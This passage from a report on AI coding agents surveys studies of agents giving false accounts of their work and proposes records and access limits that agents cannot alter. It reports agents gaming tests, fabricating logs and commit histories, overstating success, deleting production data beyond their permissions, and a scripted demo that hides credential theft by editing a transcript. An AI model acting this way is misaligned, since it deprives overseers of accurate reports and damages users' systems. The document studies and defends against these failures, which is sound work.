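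The count works out to about 18 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting per 100 sessions, although some sessions may have had several and most none. It leaves out false reports that nobody noticed and those that a developer noticed and fixed without saying anything. It would also normally miss cases where an agent corrected itself before the developer objected, so these data are of little use for estimating how often agents catch their own errors.

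Yang and colleagues used some of these episodes to measure how much effort and time it takes to resolve a disputed report. They started with 1,221 SWE-chat annotations that Tang and colleagues had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting, and kept 297 cases in which the user challenged a claim and the agent conceded or corrected it. Resolving the problem took 4.29 further user turns on average, with a median of three. The agent's recorded response and execution time averaged 12.71 minutes, with a median of 5.57, so a few long repairs account for much of the average. These times exclude the time users spent reading and testing between messages.

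Users were also unhappier in these cases. A language model labelled 40.28 percent of their messages as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90 percent of messages from other sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction must come from the software still being broken, which would annoy users even if the agent had reported it honestly.

These two studies don't independently confirm each other. Both draw on SWE-chat, and the disputed reports that Yang and colleagues examined came from the other team's labels.

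### Complaints filed on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 public issues from the repositories of 13 coding tools and models. They excluded six other systems whose issue pages mostly concerned interface bugs and setup problems. They used votes from three language models to select the issues that described a safety failure, which left 789. Human annotators read those and confirmed 547 incidents, some of which could have several labels.

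Four of the 33 labels matter most here. The first three describe what the agent wrote or supplied as evidence, not its intent.

| Label | Definition | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claiming to have acted or investigated, without evidence of having done so | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forging evidence, such as logs or data, to make a task look complete | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presenting a flawed, unsafe or unverified solution so confidently that it discourages checking | 50 | 9.1% |
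| Destructive operations | Permanently deleting data, code or system files without authorization | 134 | 24.5% |

Al Hasan and Biswas add the first three rows to get 189 incidents, but that sum counts an incident twice if it has two labels. The number of separate incidents is between 86 and 189, or 16 to 35 percent of the total. When they classify the same incidents by what the agent did, they count 60 fabrications in bug-fixing tasks alone, more than the 53 in the whole table. They evidently used different criteria for fabrication in the two classifications, so the exact counts are less reliable than the general finding that false or unverified accounts are common among these complaints.

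They also coded what contributed to each incident, again allowing more than one answer.

| Contributing factor | What it means | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction prioritization failure | The agent pursued its main task and dropped the user's restrictions | 244 (44.6%) |
| Security criticality blindness | It handled passwords or security code like ordinary files | 141 (25.8%) |
| Agentic hallucination | It acted on a plausible but wrong picture of the system | 136 (24.9%) |
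| Tool and API misconfiguration | It set up a tool or service without checking the environment | 134 (24.5%) |
| Reward exploitation | It removed a visible error, such as a failing test, without fixing the cause | 122 (22.3%) |
| Contextual retrieval failure | It lost track of the current state of the work | 105 (19.2%) |
| Safety guardrail over-triggering | It treated harmless work as a policy violation | 15 (2.7%) |

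Al Hasan and Biswas link misleading status reports mainly to instruction prioritization failure and reward exploitation. The link is plausible, since an agent that silences a failing test can then report that the tests pass. But they had to infer causes from complaints that rarely included the agent's internal records, and they sometimes relied on the agent's later confession. The agent that invented a commit history, for example, later wrote, "I tried to blame the user instead of admitting I broke it." The researchers also tried to separate model failures from failures in the surrounding software, but did so for only 15 incidents, attributing nine to the model and six to the software.

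Their conclusion that "autonomous agents rarely fail safely" goes further than complaints can support. A user whose agent got stuck, stopped and asked for help would have had little reason to file a safety complaint, so safe failures would be missing from the collection however common they were.

The same problem prevents anyone from turning 86 of 547 into a rate per task, and Al Hasan and Biswas say themselves that they can't estimate one. Suppose users gave these tools *T* tasks, a fraction *p* of the tasks ended in what the researchers call deception, and a fraction *r* of those cases became confirmed complaints. Then:

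86 = *T* × *p* × *r*, so *p* = 86 / (*T* × *r*)

Nobody has published *T* or *r*. If there were 10 million tasks and one case in 100 became a confirmed complaint, *p* would be 0.086 percent, or about one task in 1,200. If only one case in 10,000 did, *p* would be 8.6 percent, or about one task in 12. The 15.7 percent would be the same either way.

The share could also change even if agents reported their work exactly as before. If better safeguards had prevented 100 of the incidents that involved no deception, the share would have risen from 15.7 to 19.2 percent. Dividing the incidents that did involve deception by all 16,586 issues gives 0.5 percent, but this figure is no more useful because those issues include feature requests and ordinary bugs.

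### Claims of success and admissions of failure

When agents misreport their work, they usually make it sound better than it is. Yang and colleagues could classify 339 of the disputed claims, and 235 of them, or 69.3 percent, overstated success. In 110 claims the agent called something complete when a required part was missing or still wrong. In 71 it promised behaviour under conditions that its code didn't handle, and in 56 it treated a real edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. (Two claims fell into more than one of these groups.)

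The remaining categories were much smaller:

- 45 claims (13.3 percent) misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check;
- 42 (12.4 percent) gave an unsupported cause or a wrong technical rule;
- 28 (8.3 percent) credited work or information to the wrong source, object or version.

Only 13 claims, or 3.8 percent, were wrong about whether or when an action had happened or what it had changed. Agents in this sample seldom invented an action. More often, as in the false deployment reports, they overstated what a real action had accomplished.

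The 69.3 percent may exaggerate the imbalance, because users are more likely to test an agent's claims of success. They will try a feature that the agent says works and challenge the agent if it doesn't, but they may give up when told that something can't be done, leaving no challenge for researchers to find.

The audit by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it didn't depend on users' challenges. Of the 61 final reports it examined, 40 claimed that the work was complete, and the other 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. If claiming completion were unrelated to being wrong, all nine would fall in that group only about 1.6 percent of the time.

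In four of the nine false reports, the agent claimed that code worked, or that it had verified the code, when the code had never run in its final form. In one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. In another false report, Qwen3.6 said its research agent was complete and validated, though an automated judge had scored both of the agent's test cases 5 out of 100 one round earlier.

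Zero errors in 21 admissions is encouraging, but even if the runs were independent, the true error rate could be as high as about 13 percent. The tasks were also very hard. The agents that the models built from scratch scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases, and 20 of the 50 scored zero. On tasks like these, a coding agent that says its work is unfinished will nearly always be right, even if it hasn't checked the work closely.

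The 21 admissions also concerned unfinished work rather than damage. An operator therefore has some reason to believe an agent that says it didn't finish, but the audit provides no reason to believe one that says a loss is permanent. The Replit agent admitted deleting a database but falsely said that nobody could restore it.

In the tasks that added features to an existing agent, Wang and colleagues also compared the modified agents' accounts of their own work with the test environment's records. Of the 33 agents that the models delivered, 13 made at least one claim that the records contradicted. One reported applying a change exactly once when the environment had recorded no such change. Each agent ran on six hidden cases and was counted if it made even one such claim, so 13 of 33 is not the share of reports that contained a false claim.

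*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measures how often agents that failed claimed success. It compares agents' claims with the final state of simulated environments in 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and 1,879 runs of AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. In the customer-service settings where only the agent could change the system, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of failures. The figure was 3 percent in a telecom setting where the simulated customer could also make changes. The customer's actions may have exposed failures before the agent could declare success, though the tasks also differed. In AppWorld, coding agents falsely claimed success in 75.8 percent of the runs in which they assessed their own work and explicitly stated its status.

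### Whether the problem is growing

Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers in the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied had steadily fewer problems per message, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. That share can grow even when agents misreport their work less often. For example, suppose developers object 100 times per 1,000 messages and 20 percent of the objections concern a false report. If objections fall to 50 per 1,000 messages and the share rises to 25 percent, the number of disputed reports falls from 20 to 12.5 per 1,000 messages.

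Even the growth in the share of episodes with inaccurate self-reporting is uncertain. The share was higher for agents that developers run from the command line (26.66 percent) than for agents inside code editors (20.36 percent), and the command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months. If command-line agents had grown from 10 to 60 percent of all episodes, the overall share would have risen from about 21 to 24 percent even if neither kind of agent had changed. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

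Command-line agents seem to give fewer disputed reports per message than agents in code editors, even though such reports make up a higher share of their problems. Tang and colleagues report 0.051 problems per user message in command-line sessions and 0.132 in code editors. Multiplying these rates by the shares gives roughly 1.4 disputed reports per 100 messages on the command line and 2.7 in editors. This calculation is rough, and developers who hand over longer tasks from the command line may also notice fewer false reports.

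The monthly number of incident labels that Al Hasan and Biswas assigned to GitHub complaints roughly doubled from June to July 2025 and stayed high afterwards. But nobody knows how much use of the tools grew, so we can't tell from the complaints whether incidents became more frequent relative to use.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

The table shows why these results can't be averaged, even weighted by sample size, into one rate for coding agents.

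| Study | What the researchers divided by | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hasan and Biswas | Confirmed incidents from public complaints | Deception | 15.7% |
| Tang and colleagues | Episodes in which a developer objected | Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% |
| Yang and colleagues | Work reports from randomly chosen sessions | At least one unfaithful claim | 37.24% |
| Wang and colleagues | Final reports on building and score-improving tasks | A claim that the records contradicted | 14.8% |
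| Advani | Failed customer-service tasks | A false claim of success | 3% to 48%, depending on the setting |

The same agent's rate of false reports can differ widely depending on what the reports are counted against. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, succeeds at 70 and says so each time. It fails at the other 30 but claims success on 14 of them. Its false reports then make up 47 percent of its failures, 17 percent of its claims of success and 14 percent of all its tasks. If users complain about half of the false reports and about 21 other things, false reports make up 25 percent of the complaints.

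The 17 percent figure is the relevant one for a user who has just read "Done". To work it out from the 47 percent, the user would need to know how often the agent fails, which a larger sample of complaints wouldn't show. Anthropic's rate of under ten per million measures something different from both, because it covers only attempts at concealment.

### False accounts of damage to shared systems

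None of these studies measures how often agents give false accounts of destructive acts on production systems. To measure this, researchers would need to collect a set of destructive acts without regard to what the agent said about them, then compare each account with the record of what happened.

Al Hasan and Biswas report 134 incidents with destructive operations and 86 with deception, but they don't report how many had both, so the overlap could be anywhere from 0 to 86. Somebody could count it from the annotated data they released. The result would still be a count of complaints, and many of the deleted files may have belonged only to the person complaining.

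Tang and colleagues recorded damage separately from false reports. They judged the damage hard to reverse in only 11 of the 1,372 episodes with system damage, and nine of those affected the state of a project or something outside it. Their main analysis doesn't show how many of these episodes also included a false report. Their labels are public, so this could be counted, but the count would need care because GPT-5.4's labels for the severity of damage matched the experts' only 64 percent of the time. A false claim that a fix is live might not be recorded as damage, since the claim itself breaks nothing.

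Yang and colleagues include several false reports about shared repositories and a production service, but they don't count claims by the type of system involved. They also say nobody has tested whether their findings apply to companies with stricter access controls and release procedures.

Wang and colleagues tested agents in isolated containers, where nobody else depended on the result. Fourteen of the 33 modified agents allowed a change they should have refused, such as overwriting protected data, and 13 made a false claim. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many did both. But *AgentSWE* does show that researchers can measure damage and false accounts in the same runs, because the test environment recorded what changed separately from what the agent said.

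*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their instructions, uses eleven metrics, all of which measure what agents do to code, files and systems rather than how they report it. Its results show that agents often change more than the user asked for. The paper calls such behaviour "pervasive yet silent", but failing to mention an extra change is not in itself a misreport.

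A study of real systems could take a random sample of agents' deletions from a hosting company's log and obtain what each agent then told its user. The hosting company has the record of deletions and the maker of the coding tool may have the messages, so the two would have to cooperate. Until somebody does this, an operator whose agent has just deleted a production database can't use 37 percent, or any other rate from these studies, as the chance that the agent's account is wrong.

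## Why access decisions need a record the agent cannot alter

Published error rates can't tell an operator whether one particular account is true, so the operator has to compare it with something else. A short argument suggests that this should be a record outside the agent's control:

1. To decide whether to suspend an agent, what access to withdraw and how to recover, an operator needs to know what the agent did, what state the system is in and what can still be undone.
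2. In documented cases, agents' accounts were wrong about each of these.
3. Readers could not tell the false accounts from true ones by their wording.
4. These decisions therefore need a record that the agent can neither write nor edit.

The cases support the argument fairly well. But an operator can suspend an agent while knowing very little, the wording of a report is slightly useful, and a record can also be misleading.

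### What an operator needs to know

Suspending an agent on suspicion usually does little harm, except when its work is dangerous to interrupt. If an agent is halfway through converting a live database to a new structure, stopping it may leave the application unable to read the data. The operator therefore needs to know what is running at that moment.

Withdrawing an agent's access requires knowing more than what access it was meant to have. At PocketOS, a review of the access Crane had meant to give the agent would have missed the token it used.

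To recover, the operator needs to know the system's current state and which copies survive. A team that restores last night's backup over a database that is still intact will destroy everything users have entered since.

### Where agents' accounts were wrong

In at least two GitHub complaints, agents were wrong about their own actions. Issue #8549 describes a false claim about a revert, and issue #7268 describes an invented commit history. Al Hasan and Biswas report that the agent in the second case had also rewritten a data-collection layer whose design the user had told it to keep. The evidence in both cases is limited to what the user chose to post.

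The evidence about system state is better. In r4587, where the agent falsely reported that a fix was live, the session contained a result showing the older commit. A similar error nearly caused damage in issue #9551. An agent relied on an eight-day-old notes file instead of looking at the production code, concluded that the login system was broken, and proposed deleting working code to rebuild features that already existed. It later wrote, "I would have broken a working production system." An operator who accepted the agent's description would have approved the deletion.

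The Replit agent's claim that rollback was impossible is the clearest case of an agent giving a false account of what can be undone, because both the customer and the company contradicted it.

No agent is known to have made all three errors in one incident, and some agents' accounts of serious damage were accurate, as at PocketOS. The cases show only that it is unsafe to rely on the agent's account alone for any of the three subjects.

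A sceptic could reply that most reports are fine and that agents' accounts are still worth consulting. Yang and colleagues identified no unfaithful claims in 273 of the 435 reports they sampled, and at least one in the other 37.24 percent. The scores they published for their automated checker imply that 484 of 2,356 individual claims, or about one in five, were unfaithful.

But the researchers may have missed some unfaithful claims, and their sample covers reports on ordinary work, not accounts of damage.

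Even a low error rate can justify a check if the decision is important enough. Suppose a report is false with probability *p*, acting on a false report costs *L*, and checking costs *c*. If the check is reliable, it pays on average when:

*p* × *L* > *c*

If acting on a false claim that no backup exists would waste 100 hours of work, and looking for the backup takes ten minutes, then checking saves time on average as long as more than one in 600 such claims is false. If the claim is a count of pending tasks and an error would waste two minutes, the check isn't worth making. The argument therefore applies to decisions about access and recovery, and much less to the other sentences in a typical report.

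### Whether wording gives a false report away

Advani tested whether language models acting as judges could recognize an agent's false claims of success by reading the whole record of a customer-service task. He measured them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. Across five judges and five ways of asking, the best score was 0.64. Giving the judges the full task specification, which the agent had not seen, did not help.

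The judges took confident closing language as a sign of success. They rated runs that ended with words like "successfully" as more complete than runs that ended with an honest admission, regardless of what had happened.

Reading an agent's reasoning may not help either. False claims of success made up 79 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's failures, the highest share of the eight model families. In the model's written reasoning, Advani found explanations of why the action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

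Wording does contain some information, however. Advani trained simple programs on word frequencies in runs whose outcomes he knew, and they scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When one program flagged the most suspicious tenth of runs, it caught 72 percent of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13 percent. But half of the program's flags were false alarms, and the score fell to about 0.7 when he moved the programs between airline and retail tasks. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style also changed the verdict in 20 to 25 percent of cases. A program like this can help a company choose which of 10,000 conversations to read first, but an operator can't use it to determine whether a single message is true.

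Advani tested software, not people, so the evidence about human readers comes from how users discovered the false accounts in the known cases. They typically did so by retrying the plugin, looking at the pull request or attempting the rollback. The miscounted list in r4162 is an exception. The user noticed that the number looked wrong, but already knew roughly what it should have been.

### Truthgate and its pilot

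*Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) describes a series of experiments that check coding agents against a record they can't edit. The record covers an agent's commands, so the agent inevitably causes entries in it, but a program outside the agent's reach must write those entries.

In the pilot, Ghosh ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small model of about 4 billion parameters, as a coding agent on short Python projects, each with one faulty function. The agent could list, read and write files, run the tests, and submit its work as "done" or "not done" with a report. To make a task impossible, Ghosh added a test that contradicted another test on the same input. The machine hosting the agent's environment logged every write and re-ran the original tests on the final code.

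Ghosh ran 36 impossible tasks, 12 with each of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | "Not done" | "Done", problem disclosed | "Done", problem hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the tests not forbidden | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| Editing forbidden, and the agent told to say if the tests could not all pass | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Editing forbidden, without that request | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The agent hid no failure. With only 36 runs, its true rate of hiding failures could still be as high as about 8 percent.

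A record of an agent's actions isn't enough to establish that its report was false, as the nine disclosed cases in the top row also show. Ghosh's label marked all nine runs as false because the host's record showed that the agent had edited the contradictory test and then submitted the work as done. But the agent had disclosed the edit in its reports, though in terms that favored it, such as saying that it had "fixed a typo" in the test. An operator who used actions alone to identify and punish false reports would have punished the agent in all nine runs, even though it had told users about the edit.

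### Larger models, a warning and a question

For the later steps, Ghosh used 2026 models from Anthropic and a public set of programming puzzles. In the impossible versions of the puzzles, the visible tests contradicted either the specification or one another, so an agent could pass only by getting around the tests, which Ghosh calls a cheat.

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with no network access. A program on the host signed a log entry for every tool call, and the operating system counted attempts to use the network. After the container stopped, the host ran hidden tests on a copy of the files.

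Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Each time, the model added a special case to its code to fit the faulty test.

Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's instructions and ran the same 60 tasks again.

| Added sentence | Cheats in 60 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript (shortened) | 8 |
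| A person will review the work and the test results (shortened) | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

The sentences had no measurable effect on Sonnet's success at solvable tasks, although a loss would have to be large to show up in only 30 tasks. Ghosh also gave Sonnet a second command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of 60 tasks in that setting, but didn't write any of those cheats with the "private" tool.

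A plain reminder of the rule may account for much of the improvement in agents' behavior, rather than their being on the record, since the most effective sentence didn't mention a record or a reviewer. Reminders can also fail, as Lemkin's repeated instructions about the code freeze did.

Ghosh's results on disclosure are the best evidence for using agents' own accounts. After each run, he asked the agent to write a final report covering what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. In all 55 cheats in this part of the study, the report named the special case. Before he asked, Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they had written no visible text. A language model that read only the final reports caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the host's record caught 27.

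An operator should therefore ask the agent what it did. The answer may be more reliable here than in the Replit case because Sonnet had written the special case itself a few steps earlier, whereas the Replit agent was describing backups it had apparently never looked up. Ghosh's question also invited disclosure, and a user who asks only whether the work is finished may learn less.

The host's record was more useful for events that left no trace in the finished work. In three runs, Sonnet changed the test file so that the impossible test would pass, ran it, and put the original back, so the final files looked untouched. In another experiment, the agent began 5 of 40 runs by writing a report that the tests passed before it had run them. The tests failed and the agent corrected all five reports, so only the log of tool calls showed that the first versions had been false.

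Ghosh also demonstrated how an agent could hide a theft by editing its own transcript. A scripted program with no model behind it read a planted password, sent it out, and then removed those steps from a transcript stored in its workspace. A simple keyword checker that read the transcript found nothing wrong. The signed log still contained the steps, and deleting them from it made the signature check fail. An unsigned copy of the transcript kept by the host would also have revealed the theft. Catching the agent therefore depends mainly on keeping the record out of its reach, while signatures add protection against anyone who changes the record afterwards.

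No real model did this in Ghosh's tests. Sonnet never touched its transcript in 40 runs, though the true rate of tampering could be almost 9 percent. The experiments tested only one company's models, on short puzzles that affected nobody else. Ghosh also wrote the signing software, and outsiders must rely on his statement that the agents couldn't reach its keys.

### FaithDetector and its errors

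Yang and colleagues took a different approach with FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to check a report claim by claim. It receives the complete report and the session record from before the report, picks out the claims that can be checked, and compares each with the record. It returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and its reasons. In one report, an agent said it had built a list with "infinite scroll", but FaithDetector found that the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button.

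The researchers compared FaithDetector's verdicts with their own labels for 2,356 claims. Of the claims it flagged, 90.93 percent were unfaithful (its precision), and it flagged 86.98 percent of all the unfaithful claims (its recall). As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. The baseline had a precision of 78.75 percent and a recall of 59.71 percent.

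For a set of claims that includes 1,000 unfaithful ones, these rates work out as follows:

| Result | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 870 | 597 |
| Unfaithful claims missed | 130 | 403 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 87 | 161 |

FaithDetector catches 1,000 × 0.8698 ≈ 870 claims. These make up 90.93 percent of the claims it flags, so it flags 870 / 0.9093 ≈ 957 claims, of which about 87 are false alarms.

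This is good enough to guide a reviewer, who can open the excerpt beside each flag and quickly dismiss a false alarm. Withdrawing access automatically at every flag would be a poor idea. The published rates imply 463 flags in the 409 tested reports, so the agent would lose its access more than once per report on average. About 42 flags would be wrong, and many of the others would concern something minor, such as a miscounted list. The agent would also keep its access after the 130 missed claims, one of which might be that a deleted table is intact.

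False alarms would also make up a larger share of the flags if unfaithful claims were rarer than in this sample. FaithDetector wrongly flagged about 2.2 percent of the faithful claims. If one claim in 100 were unfaithful, 100,000 claims would include 1,000 unfaithful ones and 99,000 faithful ones, and FaithDetector would wrongly flag about 2,200 of the faithful ones. Only 28 percent of its flags would then be right.

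FaithDetector also depends on the session record. If an agent says no backup exists without having looked for one, FaithDetector can flag the claim as unsupported, but it can't find the backup. Yang and colleagues call it a decision-support tool and want the reviewer to keep authority over deployment and security decisions. They also warn that an agent trained to satisfy an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

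### What records leave out

Al Hasan and Biswas recommend that coding tools link an agent's claims to command traces, diffs and checks of the system's state. That would help, but an agent can often write to the places where these records are stored. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's hidden edits stayed out of the Git history.

Transcripts have similar weaknesses. Anthropic changed Claude Code's background-task notifications to state that no human input has occurred. According to its release notes, this prevents the tool from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". An investigator who finds an approval in a transcript therefore can't assume that a person gave it. Transcripts can also be missing. According to the notes for version 2.1.217, Claude Code now warns when it can't save a transcript, for instance because the disk is full. Before that, it could lose them silently.

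The tool's own display may not be independent either. In a forum post titled *Antigravity bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that it had displayed seven changed files for approval, but that an audit of the disk found the claimed work missing. This is one user's account, but a reviewer who looked only at the display could not have noticed such a fault.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes ways to make a log harder to falsify. One is storage that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Another is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. The paper reports that a NIST centre has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. It also points out that a complete log may contain personal data and details of access tokens, making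 it a valuable target for thieves.

An unaltered log may still cover the wrong system. In the July 2026 case where the address of a test database pointed to the live one, the test database's log would presumably have shown nothing unusual. An operator has to confirm which system a record describes before using it to clear an agent.

Logs also record commands without their purpose. Railway's records could not show why the PocketOS agent had deleted the volume. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes log entries that link each tool call to the session, the agent's plan at the time and the token that permitted it. An investigator could then find every call that used a particular token after the plan changed. The design is illustrative, and a plan written by the agent is still the agent's own account, although it has the advantage of predating the damage. The missing purpose matters less for withdrawing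 access than for restoring it, because the command and the token already show what the agent was able to do.

People and programs can misread a good record, too. Ghosh's scoring program at first counted a failed test as a pass because the agent had run a successful command after it on the same line, and the program checked only the final result. His rules also misidentified a variable named `nc` as the networking program of the same name. He could correct the scoring mistake and rescore the runs because the signed records still existed.

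### Checking during an outage

Independent checks take time, and operators have the least time during an outage. Crane was right to restore an old copy at PocketOS instead of waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the data.

An operator can act before a full investigation without relying on the agent's account. Suspending the agent needs little evidence, so the operator can do that first and then check only the fact that the next irreversible step depends on. For example, before rebuilding a database by hand, the operator needs to know whether a usable copy exists. Finding out why the agent deleted the data can wait until the service is running.

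Checking an agent's account doesn't always delay the repair. When Lemkin tried the rollback, he found out that the Replit agent was wrong and also got his data back.

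## How to design exclusion around unreliable accounts

An operator can't check everything an agent says, but can limit the agent's access so that fewer of its statements need checking. If the agent can't write to the production database, nobody needs to check its claim that it left the database alone. Such limits slow the work down and rarely cover every way the agent could affect shared systems, so the operator also needs rules for suspending, withdrawing and restoring access that work even when the agent's account is false.

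### A freeze the agent cannot break

If a freeze on changes exists only in a prompt, the operator relies on the agent both to obey it and to report whether it did. The operator can enforce the freeze by giving the agent a read-only database login, blocking its pushes to the main branch and turning off automatic deployment. The operator then doesn't have to trust the agent's report that it respected the freeze, because the agent had no way to break it. However, an urgent fix has to wait until a person lifts the freeze.

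Lemkin had no such switch in July 2025. Replit's closest current feature is Plan mode, introduced on September 5, 2025. The user and the agent discuss the work and draw up a to-do list, which the agent carries out later in a separate build mode. SaaStr had expected a planning mode to let Lemkin keep asking questions during a freeze, but thought it "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". That doubt is reasonable, because once the user switches to build mode for one small repair, the freeze on everything else again depends on the agent following an instruction.

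Railway splits exclusion across several settings. Abdelwahab explains that administrators can restrict an environment so other members can't see its variables, logs or configuration. Those members can still deploy to it by pushing code, so an agent with ordinary push access could change the live application without seeing its settings. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a switch that pauses automatic deployments without disconnecting the repository. An operator has to know about both settings to freeze production.

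Instructions can still help, as a one-sentence reminder of the rule did in Ghosh's puzzles. But *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* describes the problems it measured as "action-control failures", which call for changes to an agent's tools rather than better prompts. It proposes CODE-KIT, which combines purpose-built tools with guidelines about common misbehaviour. CODE-KIT reduced misbehaviour by 52 percent for smolagents and 32 percent for OpenHands, two open-source coding agents, and task completion also improved.

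These totals don't separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidelines. The benchmark's average also gives its eleven metrics equal weight, so an unnecessary file read counts as much as an unwanted deletion. A 52 percent reduction still leaves almost half of the misbehaviour in place. That may be tolerable for stray edits in a repository with a good version history, but a production database needs a limit that works every time.

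The benchmark better supports deciding access by task, as Al Hasan and Biswas recommend. In tasks that involved only writing code, agents deleted files they had not been asked to delete in at most 0.5 percent of runs. In file-management tasks, smolagents and OpenHands did so in 8 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the model. An agent that only writes code would therefore lose little without permission to delete, but one that reorganises files needs that permission, so the operator has to keep a copy of the files instead.

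Keeping agents away from risky tasks altogether would rule out much of what developers want them for, including bug fixing and setup or configuration. More than 65 percent of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed arose in those tasks.

### Separate databases for testing and live use

If an agent can reach only a development database, its claim that it touched only test data can hardly be false. After the deletion, Masad promised to separate development databases from production ones. Two weeks later, Replit's release note *August 1, 2025* (2025) described a new database pane that made the two easier to tell apart.

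When a user publishes an app, Replit now creates a production database if the development database contains data. The app finds its database through a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The agent can't modify production data, but it can usually read it through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date.

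Changes to the database's structure, such as a deleted column, reach production only when the user publishes again. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves them. But the user pays for a second database and may see a short interruption during publishing. The agent also can't correct live data, so a person has to make any urgent correction.

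Several routes to live data remain:

- A user can approve a harmful change. If an agent renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in it.
- An app may use a database from another company, with the connection stored among the project's secrets. Replit's restriction covers the production database it manages, so it presumably doesn't protect that one.
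- The published app itself can write to production. If the agent wrote code that deletes the wrong customers, the deletion happens after publication, when the agent is no longer involved.

The separation also took a long time to reach every app. Under the older system, copying an app copied its `DATABASE_URL` too, so both apps and their published versions used the same database. Replit shut down these shared databases on June 8, 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data.

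### Credentials limited by place and by action

The PocketOS agent wrongly guessed that its request would affect only staging. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the damage, as long as the volume belonged to production.

Railway already offered such tokens. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token reaches everything its user can reach, a workspace token reaches one workspace, and a project token reaches one environment in one project. The token the agent found had account-wide access. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's interface didn't make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work needed.

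All three types limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Only Railway's OAuth tokens, meant for outside applications that act for a user, carry permissions that the user approves. Some other providers offer finer control. DigitalOcean's *database:delete* describes a separate permission for deleting managed databases, so an operator can issue a token that can read information about databases but not delete them. But this permission only restricts requests to the hosting company. An agent with the database's own password could still connect and delete every table, so the database login needs its own restrictions.

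Narrow credentials mean more tokens to create, store and replace, and an agent may get halfway through a task before it discovers that it lacks a permission. They can also cause a new kind of false account. Web services normally return the code 200 when a request succeeds, but Railway also returns 200 when it refuses a request for lack of permission, and lists the refusal as an error inside the response. Railway's page describing this behavior also says, in its advice on retries, "If you received a 200, the mutation ran", where a mutation is a request that changes something. An agent that followed this advice without reading the errors could report that it had deleted data that still exists.

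Railway also runs a server that connects agents to its platform without leaving tokens on the user's disk. The user chooses which workspaces and projects the agent can reach, the tokens expire quickly, and the agent can use only a predefined set of tools. Abdelwahab says that with this restricted set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

An agent limited to predefined tools can still apply a permitted action to the wrong thing. In a July 2026 support thread, *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux (2026) describes asking Railway's agent to install a program alongside a live application. The agent created a database for the new program but put the production database's address in the program's settings, and the program overwrote the live data. Changing a setting is an ordinary installation step, so a rule against destructive commands would probably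 have allowed it. The account comes from one user, though the Railway bot that answered didn't dispute it.

### Delayed deletion and backups out of reach

Since May 1, 2026, Railway has kept a volume's data for 48 hours after a user or program deletes the volume through its API, as it already did for deletions from its dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the volume's backups. If an agent wrongly reports that a volume was unused or that its deletion is permanent, the operator can still recover the data within those 48 hours.

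The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. In April 2026, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* that Railway emails a restoration link after a deletion from the dashboard. This email is valuable because it reaches a person without passing through the agent. But a deletion on a Friday evening could become permanent before anyone reads the email on Monday. The delay also means paying for storage a little longer and keeping personal data that somebody may have had good reason to erase at once.

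The delay also doesn't cover every way to lose data. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a replaced volume and got the reply that deleted volumes have the 48-hour grace period but wiped ones don't. The delay doesn't cover overwriting either, as in the denseflux case. Abdelwahab called instant undo "a primitive available everywhere in the product", but according to Railway (2026), users couldn't cancel the pending deletion of a storage bucket from the dashboard until August 2026.

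An operator needs a backup to recover from these losses, preferably one the agent can't reach. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* describes three kinds for the database program Postgres. Volume backups are snapshots of the disk, and Railway deletes them when somebody wipes the volume. Point-in-time recovery keeps a continuous log of changes so that a user can return the database to a chosen moment. A dump is a copy of the whole database in a file that the user can store anywhere. According to the guide, only dumps stored offsite survive deleting the project or the volume.

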